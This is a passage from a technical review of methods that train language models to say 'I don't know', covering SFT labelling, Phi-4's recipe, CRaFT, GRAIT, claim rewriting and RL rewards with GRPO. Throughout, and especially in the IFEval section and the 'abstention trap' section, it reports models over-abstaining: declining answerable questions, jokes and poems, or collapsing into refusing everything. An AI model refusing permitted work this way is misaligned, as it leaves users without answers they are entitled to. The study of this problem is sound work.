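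They scored the models by average precision, which is high when a model is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. On MMLU, the score of a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model rose from 51.9 with ordinary SFT to 68.9. The 7-billion version gained only one point, and on unseen topics in another dataset it scored lower than with ordinary SFT (74.6 against 78.1). Average precision cannot reveal over-abstention because it depends only on how the answers rank by confidence. The trained models also abstained on 87–99% of the questions in three unanswerable sets, but these tests cannot reveal over-abstention either, since a model that was unsure about everything would have reached 100%.

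Testing each question only once also makes the labels noisier than repeated sampling does. If the model gets each of two similar questions right 60% of the time, they have a 48% chance of receiving opposite labels.

### The recipe for Phi-4

Microsoft's December 2024 report on Phi-4 describes the whole procedure for a released model. The developers used pretraining to put as many facts as possible into the model, and finetuning to teach it the limits of its knowledge. Without that finetuning, Phi-4 almost never said it didn't know. For example, it would make up a plausible answer when asked for the 297th highest-ranked tennis player. Abdin and colleagues dealt with this in four steps.

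1. They took trivia questions, for example from TriviaQA, and ran Phi-4 on each one several times to estimate how often it was right.
2. For each question, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer, an abstention, an impossible variant of the question, and an abstention for that variant.
3. For SFT, the target was the correct answer where Phi-4 was usually right and the abstention where it was usually wrong. Every impossible question got an abstention.
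4. For preference tuning, they paired the correct answer with an abstention, and marked the correct answer as better, wherever Phi-4 was sometimes right. Wherever it was sometimes wrong, they paired an abstention with a wrong answer and marked the abstention as better.

The impossible questions had to sound real. In the example the developers gave GPT-4o, a question about when Amelia Earhart crossed the Atlantic becomes the same question about "Edgar Greenwood". The wording doesn't show that the question has no answer, so the model can abstain correctly only by detecting that the name is unfamiliar. Making these examples also doesn't require testing which facts the model has learned.

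The preference pairs rank a correct answer above an abstention and an abstention above a wrong answer, the same order as rewards of +1, 0 and −1. A question that the model sometimes answers correctly and sometimes wrongly supplies both kinds of pair. The pairs contain only the first five tokens of each response, which presumably determine whether the model answers or abstains.

Together with safety data, this data made up only 3,000 of about 250,000 pairs in the first round of preference tuning and 44,000 of 842,000 in the second. We can learn little about over-abstention from Phi-4's growing abstention on SimpleQA, because the model could answer so few of the questions to begin with. Abdin and colleagues also concede that Phi-4 still sometimes makes up a biography when a user asks who someone is and the name is plausible. Such questions are surprisingly similar to the Edgar Greenwood questions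 in its training data.

### Weighting examples by knowledge

Lee and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no label with their knowledge score *k*, the share of five sampled answers that are right. Training multiplies the loss on each example by

w = (5k + 1) / 6.

An example that the model gets right all five times has a weight of 1, and one that it never gets right has a weight of 1/6. Only the examples that it never gets right have the IDK token after the true answer. They make up 48% of the HaluEval data but about 19% of the total weight.

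The weights matter most where the model can't tell known and unknown questions apart. If half of a group of lookalike questions score 0 and half score 0.6, then with equal weights, the best fixed prediction puts the IDK token at the end of 50% of the answers. With these weights, the share falls to 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, so the model needs stronger evidence that it doesn't know before it flags an answer.

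Lee and colleagues finetuned Llama 3.2 3B and compared it with their own version of R-Tuning, which used the same token in place of "I am unsure". The table gives percentages on three question sets. A correct answer counts as accurate even if the model flagged it.

| | HaluEval | MedQA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ordinary SFT | 31.0 | 20.4 | 62.7 |
| Accuracy, R-Tuning | 30.3 | 19.7 | 64.6 |
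| Accuracy, knowledge-weighted | 29.8 | 18.5 | 62.6 |
| Correct answers flagged, R-Tuning | 50.2 | 75.3 | 44.4 |
| Correct answers flagged, knowledge-weighted | 11.4 | 21.6 | 3.7 |
| Wrong answers flagged, R-Tuning | 89.5 | 89.6 | 73.7 |
| Wrong answers flagged, knowledge-weighted | 56.1 | 51.1 | 22.2 |

The new method flags far fewer correct answers at nearly the same accuracy, and results with Qwen2.5-3B were similar. Most of the reduction comes from how the method labels the examples. A version with equal weights flagged only 22.3%, 41.8% and 8.0% of its correct answers, and adding the weights cut those figures roughly in half. The grader also matters, because a version that graded the five answers by exact match flagged 25.4% of its correct answers on HaluEval even with the weights.

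But the knowledge-weighted model also flags fewer of its wrong answers, as the last two rows of the table show. On SciQ, it gives 78% of them without a warning. Part of the improvement therefore comes only from the model being less cautious. A rough calculation can separate this part from the rest, assuming, as the Refusal Index does, that the underlying tendencies follow normal distributions. If the R-Tuning model flagged as few wrong answers as the knowledge-weighted model, it would flag about 14%, 29% and 6% of its correct answers. The knowledge-weighted model flags 11%, 22% and 4%, which is better, but by much less than in the direct comparison.

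Which model is better depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalised. Out of 100 HaluEval questions, the R-Tuning model gives about 15 correct and 7 wrong answers without a warning, while the knowledge-weighted model gives 26 correct and 31 wrong. If a flagged answer counts as an abstention and scores zero, the knowledge-weighted model scores higher only when the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half the credit for a correct one. On SciQ, it scores higher until the penalty reaches about 1.2 times the credit. The combined score that Lee and colleagues propose gives an unflagged wrong answer zero instead of a penalty, which favours the model that flags less.

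### Why the token goes at the end

Lee and colleagues also tried putting the IDK token before the answer and using it as the whole target. Replacing the answer cut accuracy from 29.8% to 21.2% on HaluEval, from 18.5% to 7.5% on MedQA and from 62.6% to 52.7% on SciQ. That comparison is a little unfair, because a model that outputs only the token gives no answer that could be right, whereas a flagged correct answer still counts towards the accuracy of the appending model. A fairer measure is how many correct answers each model gives without a flag:

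| Position of the IDK token | HaluEval | MedQA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the answer | 26.4% | 14.5% | 60.3% |
| Before the answer | 21.7% | 8.9% | 53.0% |
| Instead of the answer | 21.2% | 7.5% | 52.7% |

Appending is still better by 5 to 8 points. The other two rows are almost the same, although one of those models then writes an answer and the other does not. So the benefit seems to come from the position of the token rather than from keeping the true answer in the target.

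An "I don't know" token at the start of a response competes with the first word of the answer, so the model has to decide whether to produce it before writing anything. When the token is appended to the answer instead, it competes only with the end of the response, and the model can use the answer it has written, which may contain some evidence about whether that answer is right. The appended token's probability stays near zero until the end, and a developer can suppress the token to use the model as an ordinary one.

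The IDK token lowers accuracy. When Lee and colleagues kept the weights but dropped the token, average accuracy over the three datasets was 39.2%. It was 37.0% with the token and 38.0% for ordinary SFT.

### Conflicting and outdated targets

Models can over-abstain much more than this when training replaces the answer with "I don't know". Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, report that such training cut accuracy on TriviaQA from 45% to 29% in one case. They trace the problem to two kinds of conflict in the training data.

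A *static conflict* occurs when two questions have similar representations in the model but opposite training targets. The researchers compared the model's last-layer representations of the questions and found that many abstention examples had a very similar counterpart among the known questions. They explain that a tiny change in the representation can change which answer is most probable, and so whether the model is right. Certainty, meaning how concentrated the model's probabilities are, changes more gradually, so similar questions have similar certainty.

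These experiments used four abstention examples for every known one. If the model cannot tell a known group from an unknown group, its best fixed prediction for both gives "I don't know" a probability of 80%, so with greedy decoding it abstains on every question in both groups. Some of the over-abstention could therefore come from the mix of examples alone.

A *dynamic conflict* arises because the model changes during training. The labels are based on what the model could answer at the start, but finetuning often makes stored facts easier to produce. The model may become able to answer a question it first got wrong, while the target for that question is still "I don't know".

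To measure this, Zhu and colleagues finetuned a copy of the model on questions it already answered reliably, then tested it again on the whole dataset. This rehearsal training, as they call it, used between 200 and 1,629 questions on MMLU and between 200 and 8,000 on TriviaQA. On MMLU, the probability that Llama 3 8B gave to the correct letter rose for 69% of the questions where it had started below one half. On TriviaQA, the corresponding figure was only 12%, or 23% with the largest rehearsal set. These figures count any rise, even from 10% to 11%, so they overstate how many questions the model learned to answer. The lower figures on TriviaQA suggest that the problem is smaller for open questions, where the model has to produce the fact rather than choose it from a list.

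### Filtering the data

Their method, CRaFT, removes examples on both grounds. It first discards unknown questions on which the rehearsed copy did no worse than the original. From the rest, it keeps the known questions on which the model is most certain and the unknown ones on which it is least certain. The original model then trains on this smaller set.

The second filter removes the unknown questions with the highest certainty, which are the ones the model gets wrong confidently and consistently. As a side effect, the filtered data does not teach the model to abstain on these questions. Repeated sampling also fails to detect these errors.

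*GRAIT* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) selects training examples by their gradients. An example's gradient is the direction in which training on it would push the model's parameters. If two gradients point the same way, training on one example also teaches the other. GRAIT keeps the abstention examples whose gradients agree best with the average abstention gradient, because these teach abstention most efficiently. It then gives less weight to examples that would also push the model to abstain on known questions.

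The table compares the methods on Llama 3 8B. Each cell gives the percentages of correct and wrong answers, and the model abstained on the remaining questions. "Standard" means every question the model got wrong is eligible for the target "I don't know".

| Training | MMLU, LoRA | TriviaQA, all parameters | TriviaQA, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67 / 33 | 67 / 33 | 67 / 33 |
| Standard | 64 / 22 | 45 / 13 | 57 / 28 |
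| CRaFT | 53 / 10 | 44 / 11 | 58 / 28 |
| GRAIT | 50 / 7 | – | 55 / 18 |

The two methods were meant to reduce over-abstention, but on MMLU both lose more correct answers than the standard recipe. The standard recipe loses 3 correct answers and avoids 11 or 12 wrong ones. CRaFT loses another 10 or 11 correct answers and avoids another 12 wrong ones.

Both papers report a gain because they use a combined score, equal to the share of correct answers minus *b* times the share of wrong ones. Here *b* is the ratio of correct to wrong answers before training, so the untrained model scores zero, as does a model that always abstains. On MMLU, *b* is about 2, and CRaFT beats the standard recipe by 34.0 to 20.4. If *b* were 1, the scores would be 43.7 and 42.3, which is hardly a difference. The value of *b* also changes with the test, and is only 0.7 on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries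 that the model mostly got wrong.

The last two columns show that the training setup can matter more than the choice of examples. With the standard recipe, Llama 3 abstained on 41% of TriviaQA questions when the researchers trained all its parameters, and on 15% when they used LoRA. CRaFT's combined score was 21.5 with full training and 2.0 with LoRA. GRAIT scored 18.5 with LoRA, well above CRaFT with LoRA but below CRaFT's earlier result with full training. The learning rates also differed, so LoRA may not be the cause of the gap. Whatever the cause, comparisons of abstention recipes mean little unless the training setups match.

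In GRAIT's tests with parts of the method removed, the selection of examples accounted for most of the method's effect. Without it, the result on MMLU was 64 correct and 21 wrong, about the same as the standard recipe. Without the weights, it was 50 and 7, the same as the full method. The choice of known examples also had a large effect. Using the questions that the model answered most reliably gave 50 and 7, while a random selection gave 61 and 21. A training set that contains only the clearest known examples apparently teaches the model to treat partly familiar questions as unknown.

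An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, remove that middle region. They train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal state whether its answer will be right, and keep only the quarter of the examples furthest from the probe's dividing line. Near the line, the probe does little better than chance. They set each target by the probe's prediction, not by whether the model answered correctly, so a lucky guess does not count as knowledge.

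They scored models by a measure that combines answering known questions with abstaining on unknown ones. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, the standard recipe scored 75.0, and training on the quarter of the examples nearest the line between known and unknown scored 73.2. Keeping only questions where ten sampled answers were all right or all wrong raised the score to 76.2, and their method reached 77.6. The simpler filter achieves nearly half of their method's modest gain without access to the model's internal state. Very strict filtering, which kept only 6% of the examples, lowered the score to 68.1.

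### The trade-off that remains

None of these methods removes over-abstention. On MMLU questions, GRAIT compared how strongly each abstention example pushes the model to abstain on unknown questions and on known ones, and found a correlation of 0.89. The examples that best teach abstention are mostly the same ones that cause over-abstention, so a developer can't simply filter out the ones that cause it. GRAIT concludes that over-abstention "can only be alleviated, but not completely eliminated".

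An and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by changing the share of training examples that kept their true answers, with the total fixed at 20,000. As that share rose, the models gave more correct answers and more wrong ones, most clearly on TriviaQA and SciQ. Developers can therefore adjust this share, much as they can adjust the penalty for a wrong answer in RL, but correct and wrong answers rise or fall together.

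The order of training stages can further reduce the number of correct answers. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) applied CRaFT to three model families, along with separate safety training to refuse harmful requests. When safety training came first, the models lost much of their general ability and gave far fewer correct answers. When CRaFT came first, they kept their general ability and their correct answers, and still learned to abstain and to refuse harmful requests. Phi-4's developers mixed abstention and safety data in the same training rounds.

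The trade-off also appears in models that answer from documents. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested two Trust-Align models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, that had been finetuned to abstain. The finetuning raised the benchmark's score for correct abstention from 36% to 89% in the smaller model and from 57% to 90% in the larger. But the two models attempted only 44% and 43% of the answerable questions, while every other configuration attempted at least 79%. Before the finetuning, the smaller model had correctly answered 43% of the answerable questions on which it now abstained, and the larger one 52%. On the questions they still attempted, both were about as accurate as before.

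## Removing unfamiliar claims from long answers

Abstention recipes for trivia can give each example a single label because a short answer contains a single fact, but a long answer contains many claims, some of which the model may not know. The Open Assistant responses that Becker and colleagues used for finetuning contain 18.5 claims on average, counting the background knowledge a writer needs, and about 2.4 of these are unfamiliar to Qwen3-4B-Base. About two thirds of the responses contain at least one unfamiliar claim. A developer who replaced all of those responses with "I don't know" would lose most of the dataset because of a few details in each.

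In knowledge-aligned finetuning, the developer splits each training response into single claims, finds those the base model cannot supply, has another model rewrite the response without them, and finetunes on the result. For example, one response correctly states that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe, but all ten of the base model's test answers gave 27%, which is dark matter's share of matter and energy combined. The rewriting model therefore removed the claim and kept the definition of dark matter.

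If the blind-guess argument also holds for single claims, a model trained on such responses should learn to leave out details it cannot recall and to abstain only when it can recall almost nothing.

### Four ways to build the responses

Finetuning a model on more accurate responses does not necessarily make it more accurate. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 7B write biographies of 500 people, with and without retrieved documents. On a separate set of people, the documents raised the share of true claims from 39% to 55%. But a model finetuned on the biographies written with documents reached only 35.7%, compared with 37.9% for one finetuned on those written without them. That gap is small, but it was much larger in preference tuning, where the model reached 23.5% when the preferred biographies relied on documents and 41.6% when they were the most accurate of the base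 model's own.

FLAME uses the base model's own responses as training targets for prompts that need facts, and human responses for the rest. Wan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Verification to Nip Hallucination in the Bud*, had earlier used a stronger model to write tests of whether a base model knew the facts in its finetuning data.

*Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) presents UNIT-cut, which removes claims from the human responses based on the probabilities that the base model assigns to their words. Suppose a response contains "Maja Jager is a Danish archer", and after "a" the model gives "Danish" a probability of 0.2, "Swedish" 0.3 and "former" 0.5. "Former" does not conflict with "Danish", so the method ignores it and scores "Danish" as 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.4. It multiplies such scores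 over the whole claim and removes the quarter of all claims with the lowest products. Because the cut-off is relative, the method removes a quarter of the claims whether the base model has learned half of them or nearly all.

Wu and colleagues also tried a version that leaves the response intact and adds a list of the uncertain claims at the end. The trained models' lists were only slightly better than chance at separating false claims from true ones, so a model can learn which claims it is unsure of without learning which are wrong. Their balanced accuracy on biographies was between 49% and 55%, where chance is 50%. Even with the best possible threshold, the underlying score rarely exceeded 65%.

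Becker and colleagues added two methods:

- *Evidence Rewrite* has the base model write a response and then a longer version of it, and keeps only the claims that a fact-checker can confirm on Wikipedia. A lucky guess passes this test.
- *Recall Rewrite* takes the human response and keeps the claims that the base model consistently recalls.

In both methods, the rewriting model can replace the response with an abstention if too little remains. Recall Rewrite did this for 302 of 3,467 examples, using the fixed sentence "I cannot answer as I have insufficient information."

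### Results on biographies

Becker and colleagues finetuned Qwen3-4B-Base with each method, using the same prompts and settings. They asked each resulting model for biographies of 500 people with Wikipedia pages, and for descriptions of 500 entities from WildHalu, a test set in which about half the entities have no Wikipedia page. Automatic fact-checking classified the claims as supported, false or impossible to verify. The table leaves out the unverifiable claims, and its rounded numbers of false claims are calculated from the other figures.

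| Training | Biographies: abstentions | Supported claims | False claims | Share supported | WildHalu: share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 4 | 5,061 | 9,000 | 36.0% | 76.6% |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 9,800 | 34.0% | 73.0% |
| UNIT-cut | 3 | 5,043 | 6,100 | 45.1% | 81.2% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 5,000 | 42.3% | 80.1% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 2,000 | 56.2% | 84.2% |

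FLAME did slightly worse than standard SFT here, whereas Lin and colleagues reported an increase from 44.7% to 49.5% on biographies with Llama 2 70B. The size of the base model may explain the difference. A model with 4 billion parameters invents much of what it writes about obscure people, and FLAME uses those inventions as training targets.

UNIT-cut removed about 2,900 false claims from the biographies and lost only 18 supported ones. Recall Rewrite removed another 4,100 false claims but also lost about 2,500 supported ones, so it is the better choice for biographies if avoiding a false claim is worth more than about 0.6 times as much as keeping a supported one. On WildHalu, where the models knew more, it removed 700 false claims and lost about 2,000 supported ones, so avoiding a false claim would have to be worth nearly three times as much as keeping a supported one. FActScore, the usual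 summary measure, does not reflect these losses because it counts abstentions as fully correct. It gives Recall Rewrite 76.4% on biographies.

Abstaining accounted for roughly 12 of the 20 points gained over standard SFT on biographies, and better biographies of the remaining people accounted for the other 8. The Recall Rewrite model abstained on 252 people. The standard model had answered for 248 of them, and for 224 of those, including the archer Maja Jager, fewer than 40% of its claims were true. Abstaining removed about 5,100 false claims and 1,400 supported ones. For the 248 other people, whom both models described, the Recall Rewrite biographies were shorter, with about 1,900 fewer false claims and 1,100 fewer supported ones. In these biographies, 56% of claims were supported, compared with 49% for the standard model.

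Two examples show how the shorter answers can be more accurate. The standard model's description of the Brandenburg Gate contained six false claims, including the wrong construction dates and the wrong material. The Recall Rewrite model's description contained 11 supported claims and no false ones. When asked about Monocle3, software for analysing gene activity in single cells, the standard model described a brain implant, while the Recall Rewrite model described the software correctly.

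Although the method makes the model guess less often, it does not make the remaining guesses more reliable. The Recall Rewrite model made 15 false claims about the Pokémon Glaceon, including that it has wings, while the standard model made four. It made more false claims than the standard model on 78 of the WildHalu prompts and 22 of the biographies.

Deleting a claim also discards whatever part of it the model does know. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) replaces an uncertain claim with a vaguer one, so a model unsure of a full date of birth might give only the year. This scored up to 35.6% better than deleting claims on a measure that combines errors with the amount of information kept. The method edits finished answers without any training, but the edited answers could serve as finetuning targets. Recall Rewrite made this kind of edit by accident when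 it changed a groundhog's daily food from "one pound" to "a modest amount". *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) instead trains a model to attach a confidence to each claim, using RL in the later stages.

### Changing only the share of familiar claims

The four methods produce data that differ in content, length and number of abstentions, so Becker and colleagues ran a further test that varied the share of familiar claims and kept the prompts and training settings the same. Every version of the data had 302 abstentions and 1,777 answers. The answers always kept the claims that need no special knowledge. Among the claims that need it, one version kept only familiar ones, another kept equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar ones, and a third kept only unfamiliar ones. The table shows the results on the 500 biographies.

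| Familiar share of knowledge claims | Claims per training answer | Abstentions | Supported claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.5 | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13.8 | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 12.6 | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

The same number of abstention examples produced 214 abstentions in one case and almost none in the others, which fits the frequency argument. Abstentions make up 14.5% of the examples. If the other answers contain facts that the model cannot recall, most unfamiliar examples have a confident answer as their target, so the best fixed prediction for an unfamiliar question is a confident answer. If those answers contain only familiar claims, nearly all the unfamiliar examples are abstentions, and abstention becomes the default. The 50% version probably behaves like the 0% version because most of its answers still contain several unfamiliar claims.

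Adding "I don't know" examples to a dataset may therefore achieve little if the other responses still state unfamiliar facts. How much the examples would help with ordinary data is uncertain, because about 79% of the knowledge claims in the original responses are familiar and the test has no version between 50% and 100%.

Removing unfamiliar claims does not produce abstention by itself either. When Becker and colleagues trained on the usual Recall Rewrite data but with 100 abstention examples instead of 302, the model abstained on 66 people instead of 252. Its share of supported claims fell to 43.9%, just below UNIT-cut's. Much of Recall Rewrite's advantage on biographies therefore depends on its abstention examples.

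The test does not control for answer length, because the responses contain fewer unfamiliar claims than familiar ones. Shorter answers tend to include only the best-known facts, so a higher share of their claims are true. Length should therefore have favoured the 0% version, yet the 100% version was the most accurate. Length may explain why the 0% version made fewer supported claims than the 50% version, but it probably doesn't explain why abstentions rose from 4 to 214.

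*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) controls length by keeping the number of claims per example the same within each comparison. It finetuned three 7-billion-parameter chat models on biographies, plot summaries and medical definitions. On biographies, 54.9% of Mistral 7B's claims were supported after training on text from Wikipedia. This rose to 69.5% after training on the model's own text, limited to claims that Wikipedia supported, and to 76.6% when a classifier based on the model's internal states chose the claims instead. The dataset chosen by the classifier was less accurate than the one checked against Wikipedia, but it produced a more accurate model. The order was mostly the same for the other models and topics.

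Those three Mistral models abstained at nearly the same rates, 27%, 28% and 29%. So training on Wikipedia claims did not suppress abstention in these models, although some of the claims were presumably unfamiliar. This comparison is less direct than the one with Qwen, because the starting models had already learned to act as assistants. The Wikipedia examples also used the first few claims of each article, which are probably among the best known. Coverage fell sharply in every case, from 63 claims per biography before the extra training to between 10 and 13 afterwards.

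### Abstention where no knowledge is missing

The Recall Rewrite model also declined requests that do not depend on factual knowledge. IFEval is a test of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as including a placeholder in square brackets. The model declined 30 of them, mostly requests for jokes, poems and other creative writing. It followed the instructions on 13% of those 30 prompts, compared with 67% for the standard model. On the other prompts, the two models followed instructions about equally well.

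Becker and colleagues traced this to the training data, where the rewriting model had put the abstention sentence after prompts such as "Tell me a funny joke!" In 114 of the 302 abstention examples, at most a quarter of the knowledge claims had failed the recall test. In seven, none had failed, including a logic puzzle about pizzas that the human response had solved correctly. They suggest that the rewriting model should never abstain when there is nothing to remove, but this rule would correct only those seven examples. A developer would also need to exclude creative prompts and set a minimum share of failed claims.

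Code is another weak point in the data, since 31% of the abstention examples contain code, compared with 14% of the others. Even so, the model scored slightly higher than the standard model on a programming test (84.3 against 83.8). Its score on school mathematics problems fell by 2.3 points, but it never abstained on them, so Becker and colleagues attribute the drop to random variation in training.

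UnknownBench measures over-abstention more directly, with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions in three sets. In one set, the unanswerable questions contain an invented concept in place of a real one. The Recall Rewrite model declined 79% of these, compared with 51% for the standard model. But its precision, the share of its abstentions that fell on unanswerable questions, was 63%, compared with 68% for the standard model. These figures imply that it declined about 47% of the answerable questions, compared with 24% for the standard model. A model this small could not have answered all the questions it declined correctly, so only some of them count as over-abstention. Precision also fell on the other two sets, by 8 to 9 points.

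The evidence comes from small models, although a run with the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 also produced more abstention and a higher share of supported claims. The training data contained only the opening exchanges of English conversations, and every biography and WildHalu prompt asked about a single person or thing. The automatic fact-checker can also mark a vague statement such as "she has released several albums" as true even when the rest of the biography is invented.

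Results from Qwen 3 Instruct, Alibaba's own finished assistant, suggest that abstaining need not reduce coverage so much. It has the same number of parameters but went through much more training. It abstained on 243 of the 500 people, almost as many as the Recall Rewrite model, but made 6,100 supported claims about the others, more than twice as many, and a higher share of its claims were supported (60.5%). Becker and colleagues caution that its training data may have included the test material.

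## Rewards for abstention, and reward models that score low when unsure

In RL, scores replace written targets. The developer only sets the scores for a correct answer, a wrong answer and an abstention, and the model's own attempts show how well it can do on each question. Nobody has to sort the examples in advance, because an unfamiliar question is one where the model's answers score badly.

### Two-valued and three-valued rewards

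Most recent studies use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model samples a group of responses to each question, usually eight, and a grader scores them. GRPO then computes the advantage of each response,

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation,

and makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all eight responses have the same score, the model learns nothing from the question.

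The usual two-valued reward gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, so an abstention scores the same as a wrong answer. Training lowers the probability of abstaining when a group of sampled responses contains a correct answer, and does not raise it otherwise. A three-valued reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer gives the model a reason to abstain rather than answer wrongly.

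*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026; first released in September 2025) compared the two schemes by training Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on factual questions from the CRAG benchmark, with another language model as the grader. Llama almost stopped abstaining early in training with the two-valued reward, but continued to abstain with the three-valued one. The table gives the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions when the models had to answer from memory, averaged over CRAG and three other question sets.

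| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 / 53 / 15 | 23 / 61 / 16 |
| SFT on the true answers | 25 / 75 / 0 | 21 / 79 / 0 |
| SFT with "I don't know" targets | 20 / 34 / 47 | 10 / 11 / 79 |
| RL, two values | 37 / 63 / 0 | 29 / 71 / 1 |
| RL, three values | 31 / 21 / 49 | 19 / 13 / 69 |

The three-valued reward removed about 33 of Llama's 53 wrong answers per 100 questions and only one correct answer. The SFT model with "I don't know" targets abstained almost as often, but it was much worse at choosing when to abstain, giving 11 fewer correct answers and 13 more wrong ones than the model trained with the three-valued reward. Its labels were lenient, assigning "I don't know" only to questions where all 256 sampled answers were wrong. Qwen lost more correct answers under the three-valued reward, about 4 of its 23.

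The SFT model also abstained on tasks where abstaining made no sense. It declined to answer 91% of a set of school mathematics problems, while the model trained with the three-valued reward declined 3% and solved 85%, slightly more than it had before training. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the three-valued reward reduced wrong answers from 29% to 21%, and correct answers stayed at 51%.

Adding knowledge labels to the reward did not help. In one variant, Wei and colleagues gave +1 for abstaining on questions the model had never answered correctly before training. When the model was given documents, correct answers minus wrong ones fell from 25.6 to 23.2 points on average. They suspect that the labels go out of date as the model improves, a problem Zhu and colleagues had observed in supervised training.

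### Changing the score for abstention

If a correct answer scores +1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention *c*, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the model's chance of being correct is above (1 + c)/2. Abstention scores of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 therefore set the threshold at 25%, 50% and 75%. When Wei and colleagues tried these three scores on CRAG with documents supplied, Llama abstained on 15%, 24% and 34% of the questions. Raising the score from −0.5 to 0 removed 7.5 wrong answers and about one correct answer per 100 questions. Raising it from 0 to +0.5 removed 3.6 more wrong answers, but also 6.1 correct ones.

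In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used the same algorithm with two small models. They varied the score on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" as a fifth option. Each cell again gives correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

| Score for abstaining | Threshold | Granite 3.3 2B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
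| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| +0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

Granite's sudden change is consistent with its accuracy before training, when it got 47% of the questions right if it had to answer. A model with that accuracy that could not tell its right answers from its wrong ones should answer every question when the threshold is below 47% and none when it is above. Granite came close to doing that, although it was right on about 70% of the few questions it still answered at a score of 0. Qwen started at 67.5%, above all four thresholds, and changed more gradually. At +0.3 it was right on 82% of the questions it answered. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but the overall pattern is too large to be chance.

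The same reward did not increase abstention on open-ended mathematics problems. Granite almost never abstained on them before training, so the grader had almost no abstentions to reward, as Goldberg had warned. After RL, the model solved 66% of the problems, got 34% wrong and never abstained.

Jha and colleagues then added an SFT stage before RL, with "I don't know" as the target for a random 30% of the examples. The resulting model answered 35% of the questions correctly, got 26% wrong and abstained on 39%. They compare this with the untrained model, which got 54% wrong. Compared with RL alone, the model with the extra stage gave 8 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, but also 31 fewer correct ones.

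### The abstention trap

The algorithm may be a second cause of Granite's jump to near-total abstention. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B with the three-valued reward on Natural Questions. Abstention rose sharply in the first steps while correct answers fell. With the smallest batch size, 64, the model soon abstained on every question. All eight responses in every group then had the same score, so learning stopped. *KARL* calls this the "abstention trap".

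It comes from dividing by the standard deviation. The table shows the calculation for a group of eight responses, six wrong (−1) and two abstentions, when an abstention scores 0 and when it scores −0.9, nearly as low as a wrong answer.

| | Abstention scores 0 | Abstention scores −0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Group mean | −0.75 | −0.975 |
| Abstention score minus mean | 0.75 | 0.075 |
| Standard deviation | 0.433 | 0.0433 |
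| Advantage of an abstention | +1.73 | +1.73 |
| Advantage of a wrong answer | −0.58 | −0.58 |

Lowering the score for abstention makes the gap between it and a wrong answer ten times smaller, but the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor. The model therefore gets the same push towards abstaining as before, even though the developer meant abstention to be barely better than a wrong answer. The push disappears only if abstention scores exactly −1, the same as a wrong answer.

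Yang, Zeng and Li (2026), in *EchoSpec*, prove the general rule. If *k* of the *G* responses are abstentions and the rest are wrong, an abstention has an advantage of

√((G − k)/k),

whatever the penalty for a wrong answer. A single abstention among eight responses gets +2.65, so the push is strongest when abstention is still rare.

The score for abstaining matters in groups that contain a correct answer. With one correct answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, an abstention has an advantage of +0.71 if it scores 0 and −0.27 if it scores −0.9. The developer therefore has less control over abstention when more groups have no correct answer. If each response has a 10% chance of being right, 43% of groups of eight have none. Gao and colleagues sampled groups of responses from Llama and Qwen before training. Among the groups from which the models could learn anything about abstention, those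 with only wrong answers and abstentions were the most common.

Abstention is the right response to a question the model always gets wrong, but the strength of the push toward it in these groups does not depend on the developer's scores, and the effect spreads to other questions. Yang and colleagues saw both problems in models that search a text collection before answering. They set the penalty for a wrong answer at 0.1, which gives a threshold of about 9%, so the models should have answered almost every question. Instead, within 50 training steps, they abstained on 61–79% of the answerable questions. When the researchers subtracted the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, abstention again depended on the penalty.

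*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* finds that RL's usual safeguard, a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, doesn't help. The paper proves, for a simplified model, that the pull of this penalty fades at the same rate as the model's chance of answering, so it is weakest when the model has almost stopped answering. In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the model stopped answering questions it could still solve within ten steps of training. A developer may not notice, because the average reward rises from a negative value towards zero as the model stops answering.

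Dividing by the standard deviation can also distort the threshold in the opposite direction. In a group of seven abstentions and one answer, the answer's advantage is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. The model then gains by answering whenever it is right more than half the time, even if the developer set a penalty of 4.5, which should make the threshold 82%.

### Ways out of the trap

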